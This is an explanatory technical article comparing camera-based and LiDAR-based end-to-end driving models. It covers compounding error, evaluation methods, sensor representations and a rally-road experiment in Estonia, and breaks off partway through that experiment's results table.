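# Camera-based and LiDAR-based end-to-end driving models: how each handles new roads and new sensing conditions

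## What end-to-end driving models do and how their generalisation is tested

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands or a planned path for a car. Most use camera images, some use LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and others combine the two. Engineers disagree about which input is better, and much of the disagreement is about generalisation, meaning how well a model handles roads, lighting, weather and sensor set-ups that were not in its training data.

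End-to-end driving goes back to 1988, when a system named ALVINN used a small neural network to turn camera and laser range finder data into a steering direction. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach from ALVINN to a 2016 network by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which revived it on modern hardware, and then to systems that plan whole trajectories through city traffic.

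The usual alternative to an end-to-end model is a modular system. Its perception module finds vehicles, pedestrians and lanes, its prediction module estimates where other road users will go, and its planning module, often a set of hand-written rules, chooses a path. Engineers can inspect each module's output, which makes faults easier to find. But they optimise each module for its own target, such as detection accuracy, which is not the same as safe driving, and the planner never receives information that the perception module discards. In an end-to-end model, the stages pass learned features to one another instead of finished lists of objects, and training adjusts the whole network to improve the driving output.

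Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a system as end-to-end even if it detects objects and draws maps internally, as long as training ties those steps to the final plan. They also allow inputs beyond the sensors, such as the car's speed, a route command or a detailed map. The output may be a steering angle or a set of waypoints, which are positions for the next few seconds that a conventional controller then follows. A map carries information about an unfamiliar road that neither camera nor LiDAR supplied, so a fair comparison of the two sensors has to give both models the same map information.

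### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Most end-to-end models learn by behavioural cloning, which means copying what a human or expert driver did in recorded situations. An experiment by Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, shows the steps plainly:

1. An expert drives while cameras record. Here the expert was an automated driver in a simulator, with access to the exact map and the position of every vehicle, and it drove for 80 hours.
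2. Each recorded moment *i* yields an image *o*, a navigation command *c* such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the expert's steering angle *a*.
3. The network *F* takes the image and the command and outputs a steering angle of its own.
4. Training changes the network's parameters *θ* to make the total squared difference from the expert as small as possible: minimise Σᵢ ‖F(oᵢ, cᵢ, θ) − aᵢ‖².
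5. In use, the expert is gone and the network's output turns the wheel.

The problems start at step 5. Training treats every image as a separate example, and all the images come from a car the expert was driving. Once the model drives, its own steering determines the next image.

Suppose a cloned model steers slightly left on a straight road, along a circle with a radius of 400 metres. Its curvature error is 0.0025 per metre, which is about the typical daytime error of a cloned camera-based model tested in *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Curvature in ordinary driving ranges over roughly ±0.05 per metre. If nothing corrects the error, the sideways offset is half the curvature error times the square of the distance. The car is therefore about 12 centimetres off its line after 10 metres, half a metre off after 20 metres and 2 metres off after 40 metres. *VISTA 2.0* counts a simulated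 run as a crash if the offset exceeds 2 metres.

The pattern of the errors matters as much as their size. Codevilla and colleagues point out that errors falling randomly left and right only make the car wobble, while a steady bias to one side ends in a crash. A human driver would correct the drift long before 40 metres, but a cloned model may not, because recordings of good driving contain hardly any views from half a metre off the lane centre. The model's output is less reliable there, so the car can drift further out, to views that are even rarer in the recordings.

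Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the general problem that mistakes can compound when a model imitates an expert. If a model errs with probability ε per decision in the situations the expert met, and mistakes did not affect later decisions, it would make about Tε mistakes in T decisions. When the model drives, the number can reach T²ε, because one early mistake can spoil every decision after it. At ten decisions per second and one error in ten thousand, half a minute of driving makes T = 300, so Tε is 0.03 mistakes and T²ε is 9.

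Their remedy, DAgger, lets the current model drive, has the expert label the right action for each situation that comes up, adds those labels to the training data and retrains. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a cost that grows with the square of the drive length T, even if it can query the expert. Driving is usually easier than the worst case, since a driver who has drifted half a metre can be back in lane within seconds. Ross and colleagues show that where the expert could recover this quickly, the cost grows only in proportion to T, provided the model's error rate is low in the situations its own driving produces. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also questions whether drive length explains why methods like DAgger have beaten plain cloning in experiments, because those experiments seldom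 separate the effect of drive length from that of the training loss.

Training on off-centre views makes a driving model much better at recovering when the car is out of position. Amini and colleagues started a car up to 30 degrees askew and 2 metres from the lane centre and counted how often each model recovered. Models trained by plain cloning recovered 27% of the time with a camera and 16% with LiDAR alone. Models trained from simulated off-centre positions, with a controller supplying the correct steering, recovered 90% and 83% of the time. The training method made far more difference than the sensor, so a comparison that varies both could mistake an effect of training for an effect of the sensor.

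### New roads, new light and new sensors

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Chen and colleagues list changes in place, weather, time of day and sensor, and the move from simulator to real road. Examining how each change affects the network's input helps in comparing cameras with LiDAR.

A new road in familiar conditions changes the layout, including the bends, junctions, lane widths and nearby buildings, while brightness and texture stay much the same. New light or weather changes the sensor measurements of the same layout, so a familiar bend becomes a dark image with glare. Changing the sensor changes how the same scene appears in the input. For example, mounting the camera 30 centimetres higher shifts the lane markings in the image, and a network that learned to steer by their old position may steer incorrectly, even at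 noon on a road from its training data.

A model can therefore pass one of these tests and fail another. LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness should affect a LiDAR-only model less than a camera-based one. But that is no reason to expect the LiDAR-only model to handle an unfamiliar roundabout better, or to keep driving well when its LiDAR is replaced with one that has fewer laser beams.

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured the effect for camera-based models by changing one factor at a time in a simulator that builds new views out of real recordings. One model, which used image features from the large pretrained network BLIP-2, had only rural summer daytime driving in its training data. It completed every test run in those conditions, 92.1% of runs at night, and 60.6% on urban roads by day. On urban roads at night it completed 84.8%, so two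 shifts together can hurt less than one alone. (The researchers suggest that street lighting may bring back useful edges in the image.)

On average across the models tested, switching from rural to urban roads or from day to night reduced performance by about 31% in each case, while rain reduced it by about 7%. Each run lasted at most 200 simulator steps, or under seven seconds, so the figures are better evidence of which changes reduce performance than of how far any of these models could drive.

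Real data seldom changes one factor at a time. *CityGen* (2026) notes that cities differ in appearance, road topology and traffic patterns all at once. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) evaluates SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, after training it only on Boston recordings. Its planned path was on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres away in three districts of Singapore, where traffic also keeps to the other side of the road. The result shows that the model generalises poorly to a new city, but not which of the differences caused the larger error.

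The Singapore test was zero-shot, meaning the model had no training data from the new place. *RoCA* (2025) reports zero-shot results separately from results after adaptation to the target city. This separation is important because adaptation measures how fast a model can learn a city, which is a different skill from driving there without training data. Zero-shot tests also vary in difficulty. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), large models from the British company Wayve can transfer zero-shot to cities similar enough to their training data, but need new demonstrations where traffic patterns are distinctly different.

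### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded sensor data for one moment and outputs a path, and the tester measures how far that path lies from the one the human driver took. The model's output does not affect the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model's commands move the car, in a simulator or on a road, and so determine the sensor data the model receives next. Open-loop tests are inexpensive, repeatable and easy to run on real sensor data. Closed-loop simulation takes longer, varies more from run to run and depends on artificial or reconstructed sensor data. Closed-loop tests on real roads need a car and a safety driver.

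The obvious weakness of an open-loop test is that it cannot reveal compounding error. The car that drifts left by 0.0025 per metre gets the same good mark at every frame, because each frame starts from the recorded position in the middle of the lane. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) describe two further weaknesses in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. Recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average over it hides the rare moments that matter. Distance from the human's path is also a crude measure of danger, because a metre to the left scores the same as a metre to the right even if there is a lorry on the left.

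Amini and colleagues ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on the same models. By day, their cloned camera-based model had a squared open-loop error of 0.64 (in hundred-thousandths), against 3.01 for the model trained from off-centre positions. In closed-loop simulation, however, the cloned model crashed in 8.0% of runs and the other in 0.2%. Open-loop error can also rank sensors wrongly. On rural roads, the cloned LiDAR-only model had a lower error than the camera-based model (0.61 against 2.10) but crashed in more runs (33.0% against 9.4%).

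Wider surveys of models also found that prediction error is a poor guide to driving quality. Codevilla and colleagues found in 2018 that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how they drove. Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with more towns and more measures of driving quality and found an even weaker relation. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the path error of seven published models with their closed-loop driving scores and found a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but the model with the smallest path error, UniAD, had the second-worst driving score.

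Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which a small network matched the best open-loop scores on nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. The network received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road. Because a model can match these scores without seeing the road, they are a poor way to compare camera-based and LiDAR-based models.

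Open-loop results are still somewhat informative. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses more varied traffic, the model with the largest path error was also the worst closed-loop driver, although the best open-loop model was not the best driver. Scores based on collisions, road edges and progress along the planned path predict closed-loop driving better than plain distance does. Wang and colleagues compared eight models and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between one such score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, and closed-loop driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, which seems about right.

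On real roads, the common closed-loop measure is distance per intervention, the distance driven divided by the number of times the safety driver had to take over. The measure is simple, but it is easy to read too much into it. Over 40 kilometres, two interventions give 20 kilometres per intervention and four give 10, but that twofold difference could easily be due to chance. The figure also depends on when the safety driver steps in. Amini and colleagues took over once the car had left the road; a more nervous driver would intervene more often and give the same model a lower figure. Each takeover also returns the car to its lane, so the measure does not show how badly the car would have driven without it.

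### Three comparisons that people confuse

Claims that "LiDAR generalises better" or "cameras are enough" rest on three quite different kinds of comparison.

Comparing a camera-based model with a LiDAR-only model tests which sensor's data is the better basis for driving on its own. To isolate the effect of the sensor, both models need the same training drives, training method and test routes. Their networks are harder to match because images and laser measurements come in different forms. Amini and colleagues gave both models the same final layers but different networks for reading the sensor data, so part of any difference in performance may come from the networks. The result also applies only to the task tested. For example, a lane-following test would not show that LiDAR does not record the colour of a traffic light.

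The best way to measure what LiDAR adds to a car that already has cameras is to train one design twice, with and without the LiDAR input. Published rankings rarely include this comparison. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested five camera-based models and one fusion model, TransFuser++, which uses both cameras and LiDAR, on pairs of simulated routes that differed only in one unfamiliar element. The fusion model had the best combined score on the unfamiliar routes, 67.5 against 62.2 for the best camera-based model. But it differed from the other models in much more than its sensors, and its score fell 16.5% from the familiar routes to the unfamiliar ones, slightly more than the 15.1% drop for HiP-AD, a model with six cameras.

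One of their scenarios shows why such a ranking is weak evidence about LiDAR itself. A wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The scores of all four models that the researchers examined closely, including TransFuser++, fell from around 100 to zero. A printed road may look real in a camera image, but the wall was a solid surface in TransFuser++'s LiDAR data, and the trained network failed to act on it. A fusion model may therefore fail even when it has the information it needs, and its success does not show that LiDAR would have sufficed without the cameras.

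People compare whole vehicles, such as one company's robotaxis with LiDAR and another's cars without it, to find out which service drives more safely where it operates. Passengers and regulators need to know this, but the comparison shows very little about sensors, because the vehicles also differ in software, maps, training data, operating area and human assistance, and they need not be end-to-end systems. To isolate the effect of LiDAR, one company would have to run otherwise identical cars with and without it on the same routes, and train a model properly for each.

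## What cameras and LiDAR record and how a network reads it

A camera is a passive sensor. It collects light from the sun, street lamps or the car's headlights reflected off the scene, and stores how much red, green and blue light reaches each pixel. The image is dense and shows fine texture, such as lane paint, gravel and the lettering on a sign. It does not record distance, so a small car nearby and a lorry further away can fill the same pixels.

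LiDAR is an active sensor that sends out short infrared pulses and times their return. If a pulse comes back after time *t*, the surface is at distance d = ct/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A wall 20 metres away returns the pulse after about 133 nanoseconds. *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues, 2022) compared a camera with the OS1, a spinning LiDAR made by Ouster (2021), on Estonian rally roads. The OS1's laser works at 865 nanometres, just beyond visible red, and the sensor measures the distance to matt surfaces to within about 3 centimetres.

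Sunlight can interfere with LiDAR even though the sensor emits its own light. The Ouster OS1's laser operates at 865 nanometres, and sunlight contains infrared at the same wavelength, so the sensor has to detect its own pulse against that background. In bright sun, Ouster rates the OS1 as reliably detecting a surface that reflects 80% of the light at up to 100 metres, and one that reflects 10% at up to 45 metres. At night the background disappears, so the laser measurements should, if anything, improve.

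A spinning LiDAR is also slower than a camera. If it rotates ten times a second, a car travelling at 72 km/h moves 2 metres during each sweep, so the beginning and end of the sweep show the road from different positions.

### Colour, depth, intensity and ambient infrared

An Ouster sensor stores several numbers for each direction it measures. Ouster's *Lidar Data*, the technical description of the format, lists the distance in millimetres, the "signal" (the number of laser photons that return, which most papers call intensity) and the number of ambient near-infrared photons, which don't come from the laser. A change in conditions affects these numbers in very different ways.

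| What the sensor records | Day to night | Summer to snow | One road to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (camera) | Changes drastically, since only headlights and lamps light the scene | Changes drastically, with a brighter image and less contrast between road and verge | Surfaces, plants and buildings change, but overall brightness is similar |
| Depth (LiDAR) | Should barely change | Changes where snow forms banks or fills ditches | Changes with the layout |
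| Intensity (LiDAR) | Should barely change | Changes, because snow reflects infrared differently from gravel and leaves | Changes with the road surface and its markings |
| Ambient infrared (LiDAR) | Falls towards zero away from lamps | Changes with the snow and the low sun | Much like a black-and-white photograph |

Unlike the other LiDAR channels, ambient infrared is a passive measurement. In Ouster's *The Camera Is in the Lidar*, an article introducing these images, the ambient image shows clouds and the shadows of trees. A driving model that relies heavily on this channel has the same weakness at night as a camera-based model, even though all of its input comes from LiDAR.

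Tampuu and colleagues expected night to have little effect on LiDAR depth and intensity, but they could not tell in advance how much snow would disturb a LiDAR-based driver. Pictures of one spot on their route in summer, autumn and winter show why. The road surface looks quite different in the intensity channel from season to season, while the depth channel hardly changes. But depth gives a model little indication of where a gravel road ends between flat fields, since the road and the low plants beside it are at nearly the same height.

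Intensity also depends on distance and on the individual sensor's sensitivity. The returning signal weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so a patch of road at 40 metres returns about a quarter as many photons as the same patch at 20 metres. Because sensitivity varies between sensors, a model trained on one LiDAR's raw signal could therefore receive different values from a replacement unit on the same road. Ouster's *Calibrated Reflectivity* describes a value corrected for both distance and sensitivity, which should reduce that risk. It runs from 0 to 100 for matt surfaces and from 101 to 255 for retroreflective ones such as road signs.

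The last column of the table is much less favorable to LiDAR, because a new road layout changes the depth measurements just as it changes a photograph. LiDAR could still help indirectly. Tampuu, in a blog post also titled *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, suggests that LiDAR-based driving may need less data in some cases. If a bend gives much the same measurements in July and on a November night, one recording can teach a LiDAR-only model to drive it in both conditions. A camera-based model may need a recording of each, which leaves less room for new bends if the total amount of recorded driving is fixed.

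### What LiDAR cannot read

An ordinary LiDAR cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. It emits a single wavelength and measures how strongly the lamp's housing and lens reflect it, which is the same whichever lamp is lit. For the same reason, it cannot detect whether brake lights or indicators are on. Lane markings, however, can appear in the intensity channel even though they have no height, because paint often reflects more infrared than asphalt does.

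This limitation affects how to read published results. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) points out that several impressive LiDAR-based driving models were tested with a detailed map and the true state of every traffic light as extra inputs. In a real car, cameras would have to supply the traffic-light state. A good score under those conditions is evidence about LiDAR's geometry, but it doesn't show that a model can drive through a city with LiDAR alone.

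LiDAR hardware is starting to record colour, as cameras do. Ouster's *Introducing the REV8 OS Family* announced sensors in 2026 that record red, green and blue for each point, and the company says they can interpret brake lights and road signs. A laser of one wavelength cannot supply three colours, so the colour measurement must be passive, using light already in the scene. Ouster rates it down to 1 lux, which is very dim. A driving model that used this colour along with the laser measurements would effectively be a camera-LiDAR fusion model.

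### LiDAR as an image

A LiDAR measurement is a point with three coordinates and an intensity, (x, y, z, i). A sweep produces a long, unordered list of these points, called a point cloud, but most vision networks take a regular grid as input. Engineers therefore have to choose a grid, which determines what information reaches the network.

The simplest choice is a LiDAR image. Amini and colleagues convert each point to a direction and a distance:

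- distance d = √(x² + y² + z²)
- horizontal angle α = arctan(y/x)
- vertical angle β = arcsin(z/d)

The two angles of each LiDAR return select a pixel, which stores the distance. Further channels can hold intensity and ambient infrared. All the channels come from the same sensor, so they line up exactly. A camera and a separate LiDAR, by contrast, have different blind spots and frame rates, and engineers have to calibrate them against each other and keep them calibrated. An unmodified image network can also read LiDAR data in this format, so researchers can train identical networks on both sensors.

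Two papers with several authors in common differ on how much this format loses. Amini and colleagues describe the conversion as lossless, while Liu, Amini and colleagues (2021) write in *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation* that reducing LiDAR to two dimensions loses critical geometry. Both can be right, because the image stores every point but doesn't place points side by side only when they are close in space. One could recover the point cloud from the image, but an image network combines neighbouring pixels, and these can belong to a lamp post 8 metres away and a house 40 metres away. The network has to learn from the depth values that the two are unrelated.

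Practical shortcuts discard more information. Tampuu and colleagues kept only the 90 degrees in front of the car, reduced distances from 0 to 50 metres to 256 levels and set everything further away to zero. Each level therefore covers about 20 centimetres, whereas the OS1 reports distance in steps of 0.3 centimetres. This loss is probably harmless for following a road at moderate speed, but it would matter more on a motorway, where a stationary car 80 metres ahead would be missing from the depth channel.

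### A worked example: spacing at 20 metres

When a 90-degree view is spread over 264 pixels, which is close to the input Tampuu and colleagues gave their networks, each pixel covers 90/264 ≈ 0.34 degrees. At a distance of 20 metres, two pixels side by side show points 20 × tan(0.34°) ≈ 0.12 metres apart.

The OS1 has 128 laser channels spread over 45 degrees vertically, and its user can choose 512, 1,024 or 2,048 measurements per rotation. The spacing follows from the same formula:

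| View | Angle between neighbours | Spacing at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Image, 264 pixels across 90° | 0.34° | 12 cm |
| OS1 sideways, 512 per rotation | 0.70° | 25 cm |
| OS1 sideways, 1,024 per rotation | 0.35° | 12 cm |
| OS1 sideways, 2,048 per rotation | 0.18° | 6 cm |
| OS1 vertically, 128 channels | 0.35° | 12 cm |
| OS1 vertically, 32-channel version | 1.45° | 51 cm |

The vertical figure agrees with the 0.35 degrees in Ouster's *Explore our sensor options*. A 264-pixel input therefore has almost one pixel per beam at the LiDAR's middle setting. A camera can have much finer resolution. One with a 120-degree field of view and 1,920 pixels across would average about 0.06 degrees per pixel, or 2 centimetres at 20 metres. Tampuu and colleagues shrank their camera images to the size of the LiDAR images, which makes the comparison of networks fair but removes the camera's higher resolution,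 one of its main advantages.

Each of the OS1's laser beams leaves the sensor 9.5 millimetres wide and spreads by 0.18 degrees, so at 20 metres it is roughly 7 centimetres across. The beams are 12 centimetres apart at that distance, so a thin pole can stand in the gap between two of them and return little or nothing. At 50 metres, the spacing is about 31 centimetres.

The gaps are much larger along the road surface, because the beams strike it at a shallow angle. If a LiDAR is 2 metres above a flat road, a beam pointing 5.7 degrees down hits the road 20 metres away, and the next beam up hits it at about 21.3 metres. This leaves more than a metre of unmeasured road between neighbouring rings of points, where a low object such as a brick can easily lie. In an image of the same angular resolution, each pixel covers an equally stretched patch of road, but it averages the light from the whole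 patch, so the patch leaves at least some trace.

### LiDAR from above and in three dimensions

A bird's-eye-view grid shows LiDAR points from above rather than from the sensor's position. Chitta and colleagues divide the area extending 32 metres ahead of the car and 16 metres to each side into 256 × 256 cells, each 12.5 centimetres square. In each cell, they separately count the points at or below ground level and those above it, which gives the network an image with two LiDAR channels.

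A big advantage of this format is that an object stays the same size at any distance. A car 2 metres wide spans 16 cells whether it is 5 or 30 metres away, whereas in the LiDAR image above it would shrink from about 66 pixels to 11. The planned path is also drawn from above, so the network does not have to convert between views. But two height bins capture very little about shape. A low wall and an overhanging branch both count as "above ground", although a car can drive under the branch. Chitta and colleagues' version also omits intensity, so lane paint disappears, and it contains nothing beyond 32 metres.

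Voxels, which are small cubes of space and the three-dimensional version of pixels, keep the height. Liu and colleagues use cubes with 20-centimetre sides, which separates the branch from the wall. The drawback is the number of cubes. A region 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 6 metres high contains 7.5 million of them, and halving the side would make it 60 million. Nearly all of them are air. The LiDAR in Liu and colleagues' car produces over 2 million points per second, or some 200,000 per sweep. After they discard the nearest points and merge the rest into voxels, about 40,000 voxels remain, around half a percent of those in the region.

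Sparse convolution exploits this emptiness. An ordinary three-dimensional convolution visits every voxel and computes a weighted sum over it and its 26 neighbours. A sparse convolution works from a list instead:

1. It stores only the occupied voxels, each with its coordinates and features.
2. For each occupied voxel, it looks up which neighbours are also on the list.
3. It computes the weighted sum over those neighbours and skips the rest.

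The saving in arithmetic is very large, but graphics processors are built for large, regular blocks of data, and neighbours in space may be far apart in memory. Liu and colleagues halved the number of feature channels in one such network, which should have cut the arithmetic to a quarter, but the network ran only 1.1 times faster. They also reported that leading 3D networks need 14 times as much computation as comparable image networks, so they designed a lighter network for their car.

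Voxels also have a resolution limit. A kerb 12 centimetres high can fall into the same layer of cubes as the road beside it, and the step is then lost unless the network also receives the exact heights of the points.

### Camera features in the image and from above

A camera-based model, by contrast, receives its data as a regular grid, but each pixel marks a position in the image, while planning a path requires positions on the ground.

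One option is to keep the features in image coordinates and let later layers learn how image positions relate to steering or waypoints, as Chitta and colleagues do for the camera half of their fusion model. This approach discards nothing and avoids depth-estimation errors, but the learned relation holds only while the camera's height and tilt stay the same.

The other option is to lift the features into a top-down grid. Each pixel corresponds to a ray leaving the camera, and the network must estimate how far along that ray the surface lies to place the feature in a cell. Small errors in angle become large errors in distance. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and a marking is 20 metres away, 4.3 degrees below the horizon. If the car's nose tips down by half a degree under braking and the model does not correct for it, the marking appears to be 22.6 metres away. The OS1 would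 measure the distance to the same marking along its beam to within a few centimetres, whatever the car's tilt.

In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a version of TransFuser without LiDAR to draw a top-down map as a side task, which gives an idea of how well a camera-based model recovers the ground plan. The drawn and true areas overlapped by 62% of their combined area for roads but only 27% for vehicles. A vehicle drawn a metre or two from its true place scores very badly on this measure, so the low figure need not mean that the model missed the vehicles.

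### Pretraining and inferred geometry

LiDAR thus supplies the geometry that a camera-based model must infer. One advantage of cameras is that image networks can learn from very large numbers of pictures before they are trained on driving recordings. According to *S2Planner* (2026), the image model DINOv3 was trained on 1.7 billion images. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a camera-based planner whose image network learns from four large pretrained models at once, including one for depth, and needs no hand-drawn labels of objects or lanes.

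No LiDAR dataset is that large. *Representation Learning for Point Cloud Understanding* (2025) reports that public 3D datasets are orders of magnitude smaller than image datasets. *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* (2026) identifies the shortage of large labelled datasets as a main reason 3D methods lag behind image methods.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether pretraining makes a car drive better in unfamiliar places. During training, they pushed the internal features of three camera-based planners towards those of a large pretrained vision model, without changing the planners' size. Scores on NAVSIM, which rates planned paths on recorded city scenes, rose by 5.4, 7.4 and 10.9 points out of 100. As a control, the researchers repeated the training for two of the planners with an untrained vision model as the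 target, and the scores fell by 1.6 and 1.7 points. The gain therefore came from what the vision model had learned, not from the extra training objective.

They then tested the planners zero-shot in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real images. Pretraining again raised the scores, by 2.7, 6.4 and 3.0 points, but the best planner reached only 28.6 out of 100. In the most difficult group of scenes, one planner improved, one stayed level and one got slightly worse.

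A planner that already used DINOv3 as its image network gained another 2.5 points when Zhang and colleagues aligned it with VGGT, a vision model trained on three-dimensional structure. Pretraining can apparently give a camera-based model some geometric skill, which narrows LiDAR's advantage.

Pretraining can also make a driving model worse on new roads. According to *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026), general-purpose image networks keep details of sky, vegetation and buildings, and a driving model can learn to rely on them for steering. This works on the training roads but fails where the scenery is different.

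LiDAR networks can learn from camera networks through distillation. Researchers record a scene with both sensors and train a LiDAR network to reproduce the features that a pretrained image network computes for the same spot. *Forging Spatial Intelligence* (2025) calls this indispensable for labelling LiDAR points by object type, especially when labelled data is scarce. *TOLiD* (2026) cites work in which distillation over several types of LiDAR also improved performance across sensors. *Representation Learning for Point Cloud Understanding* notes that the LiDAR network may discard geometric detail that the image network never had. These results concern object recognition, so they don't show how much distillation would help a LiDAR-only driving model.

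Networks trained on camera images may also work directly on LiDAR images. The LiDAR manufacturer Ouster ran SuperPoint, a network trained on ordinary colour pictures to find distinctive points, directly on intensity and depth images and reported striking results. The demonstration included no measurements, but it makes sense that a network trained to find edges and corners would find them in an infrared picture too.

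### Why moving a LiDAR changes more than its position

Moving a LiDAR to a new mounting position changes its point cloud by more than a rotation and a shift. Amini and colleagues explain why applying Ψ′ = RΨ + t to every point does not give the network the input it would have received from the new position.

LiDAR points mark where the beams land, so their pattern depends on the sensor's position. On a flat road, a beam at angle β below the horizontal lands at distance r = h/tan β, where *h* is the sensor's height. Raising the LiDAR from 1.8 to 2.1 metres enlarges every ring of points on the road by a sixth, so the ring at 20 metres moves out to 23.3 metres. Lowering all the recorded points by 30 centimetres relative to the sensor would leave that ring at 20 metres, a pattern the same LiDAR could not produce at the new height.

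Changing a LiDAR's height also changes which parts of the road are hidden. Suppose the far end of a parked car's roof is 10 metres away and 1.5 metres high. With the LiDAR at 1.8 metres, the car hides the road behind it up to 60 metres away. With the LiDAR at 2.1 metres, it hides the road only up to 35 metres away. The higher LiDAR therefore measures 25 metres of road for which the lower one recorded no points, and shifting the recorded points cannot fill that gap. If the LiDAR is lowered instead, the old recording contains points that the car should now block.

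To simulate a moved LiDAR, Amini and colleagues shift the points, delete any that nearer surfaces would hide, fill the gaps with a small network and sample the result along the sensor's original beam directions. The filled parts are guesses based on neighbouring measurements. These guesses are reasonable when the sensor moves a metre sideways, but less reasonable for 25 metres of newly visible road.

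Turning a LiDAR on the spot is a much milder change, because the beams still start from the same place and reach the same surfaces. Liu and colleagues could therefore create extra training examples by rotating recorded point clouds by up to 10 degrees, without recasting the beams.

Moving a camera also changes what is hidden and shifts nearby objects in the image more than distant ones. The top-down formats handle a moved camera or LiDAR better. If engineers measure the sensor's new position and enter it into the software, a wall 15 metres ahead stays in the same grid cell, and only the density and pattern of the LiDAR points around it change. In a LiDAR image, the same wall moves to other pixels, and the road's depth values change in every row.

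### Predictions for the driving experiments

These differences lead to predictions that driving tests could prove wrong:

1. **Night.** A model trained by day on LiDAR depth and intensity should drive almost as well in the dark, while a camera-based model trained on the same drives should get much worse. A LiDAR-only model that fails at night probably relies on ambient infrared.
2. **Snow.** LiDAR-only models should lose more from snow on the ground than from darkness, and most of the loss should come in open country, where depth gives little help.
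3. **New roads in familiar light.** Neither sensor should have a large advantage if both networks are small and start from scratch. A camera-based model with large-scale pretraining should do better on new roads than the same model without it. If LiDAR-only models still led by a wide margin against pretrained cameras, measured geometry would be worth more than the pretraining results suggest.
4. **Towns.** Adding LiDAR to cameras should mainly reduce collisions and other errors of distance. It should do little for red-light violations, and a LiDAR-only model without outside information about the signals should commit many of them.
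5. **Moved or replaced sensors.** A LiDAR-only model should suffer when its LiDAR moves, even in conditions where it otherwise drives well. With the new position entered correctly, models that use a top-down grid or voxels should suffer less than models that use a LiDAR image. Switching from 128 beams to 32 should hurt all three, because correcting the position does not restore the missing points.

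## Rally roads in Estonia: one network trained on camera images and on LiDAR images

To test such predictions on a road, researchers need to train one network design on the same drives with each sensor, then let both versions steer the same car. Tampuu and colleagues at the University of Tartu came close to this in 2021 and 2022. They trained one version of a small network on camera images and another on LiDAR images, then tested both on a narrow gravel road that is also a World Rally Championship stage.

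The LiDAR-only models did at least as well as the camera-based ones by day on a road that was not in the training drives. They also kept driving at night and in snow, while the camera-based models immediately left the road. But mistakes during testing made the comparison much less clean than planned.

### One network, two inputs

The team recorded human driving in both directions on Estonian rally stages from May to October 2021, with a camera and an Ouster OS1 LiDAR on the same Lexus. They used about 460 kilometres for training and another 80 for validation, roughly 15 hours of driving in all. The weather ranged from sunshine to heavy rain, but all the training drives took place in daylight and none in snow.

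The network was a slightly modified PilotNet, the small design that NVIDIA introduced in 2016. Both versions worked the same way:

1. The software cuts the image down to the 90 degrees in front of the car and removes the bonnet and everything above the horizon.
2. It shrinks the camera image to the size of the LiDAR image. Each input is then about 260 pixels wide and 66 high, with three channels: red, green and blue for the camera; depth, intensity and ambient infrared for the LiDAR.
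3. Five convolutional layers extract features from the image, and four fully connected layers turn them into one number, the angle of the steering wheel.
4. Training minimises the average absolute difference from the human driver's steering angle. It stops when the error on the validation recordings has not improved for ten passes through the training data.

The team deliberately chose a small network because, with only 15 hours of driving, a more powerful one might have overfitted and hidden the effect of the input. They used plain behavioural cloning and added no off-centre or rotated views to teach the models how to recover from a drift. They trained three models per sensor, because two training runs of the same network can produce models that drive quite differently.

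Each model drove a 4.3-kilometre section of a rally stage near the town of Elva in both directions. The models controlled only the steering. The car's speed was set to 80% of what a human had driven at the same spot, because full human speed proved too dangerous with the weaker models. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (Balesni, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2023) used the same rule near Elva, where it meant a speed of at most 40 km/h.

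A safety driver took over whenever the car seemed in danger. The team counted a takeover as an intervention only if the driver had to force the wheel against the model's steering, and excluded takeovers at junctions and for oncoming traffic.

A journal reviewer asked for a comparison with an existing driving model. In their published reply, Tampuu and colleagues said that they knew of no results from similar roads, and that most driving models are too sensitive to sensor placement to work on another team's car. They had tried a commercial driver-assistance device from comma.ai, which keeps its lane well on ordinary roads between cities, but it missed most of the turns on the rally road. The road is clearly hard for systems designed for marked lanes, but the study's results can't be used to compare its LiDAR-only models with the best camera-based systems, which use larger, pretrained networks.

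### The unseen track by day

| Model | Distance | Interventions | Distance per intervention | Average offset from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 | 8.46 km | 2 | 4,232 m | 0.23 m |
| Camera 2 | 8.36 km | 4 | 2,091 m | 0.24 m |
| Camera 3 | 8.39 km | 7 | 1,199 m | 0.24 m |
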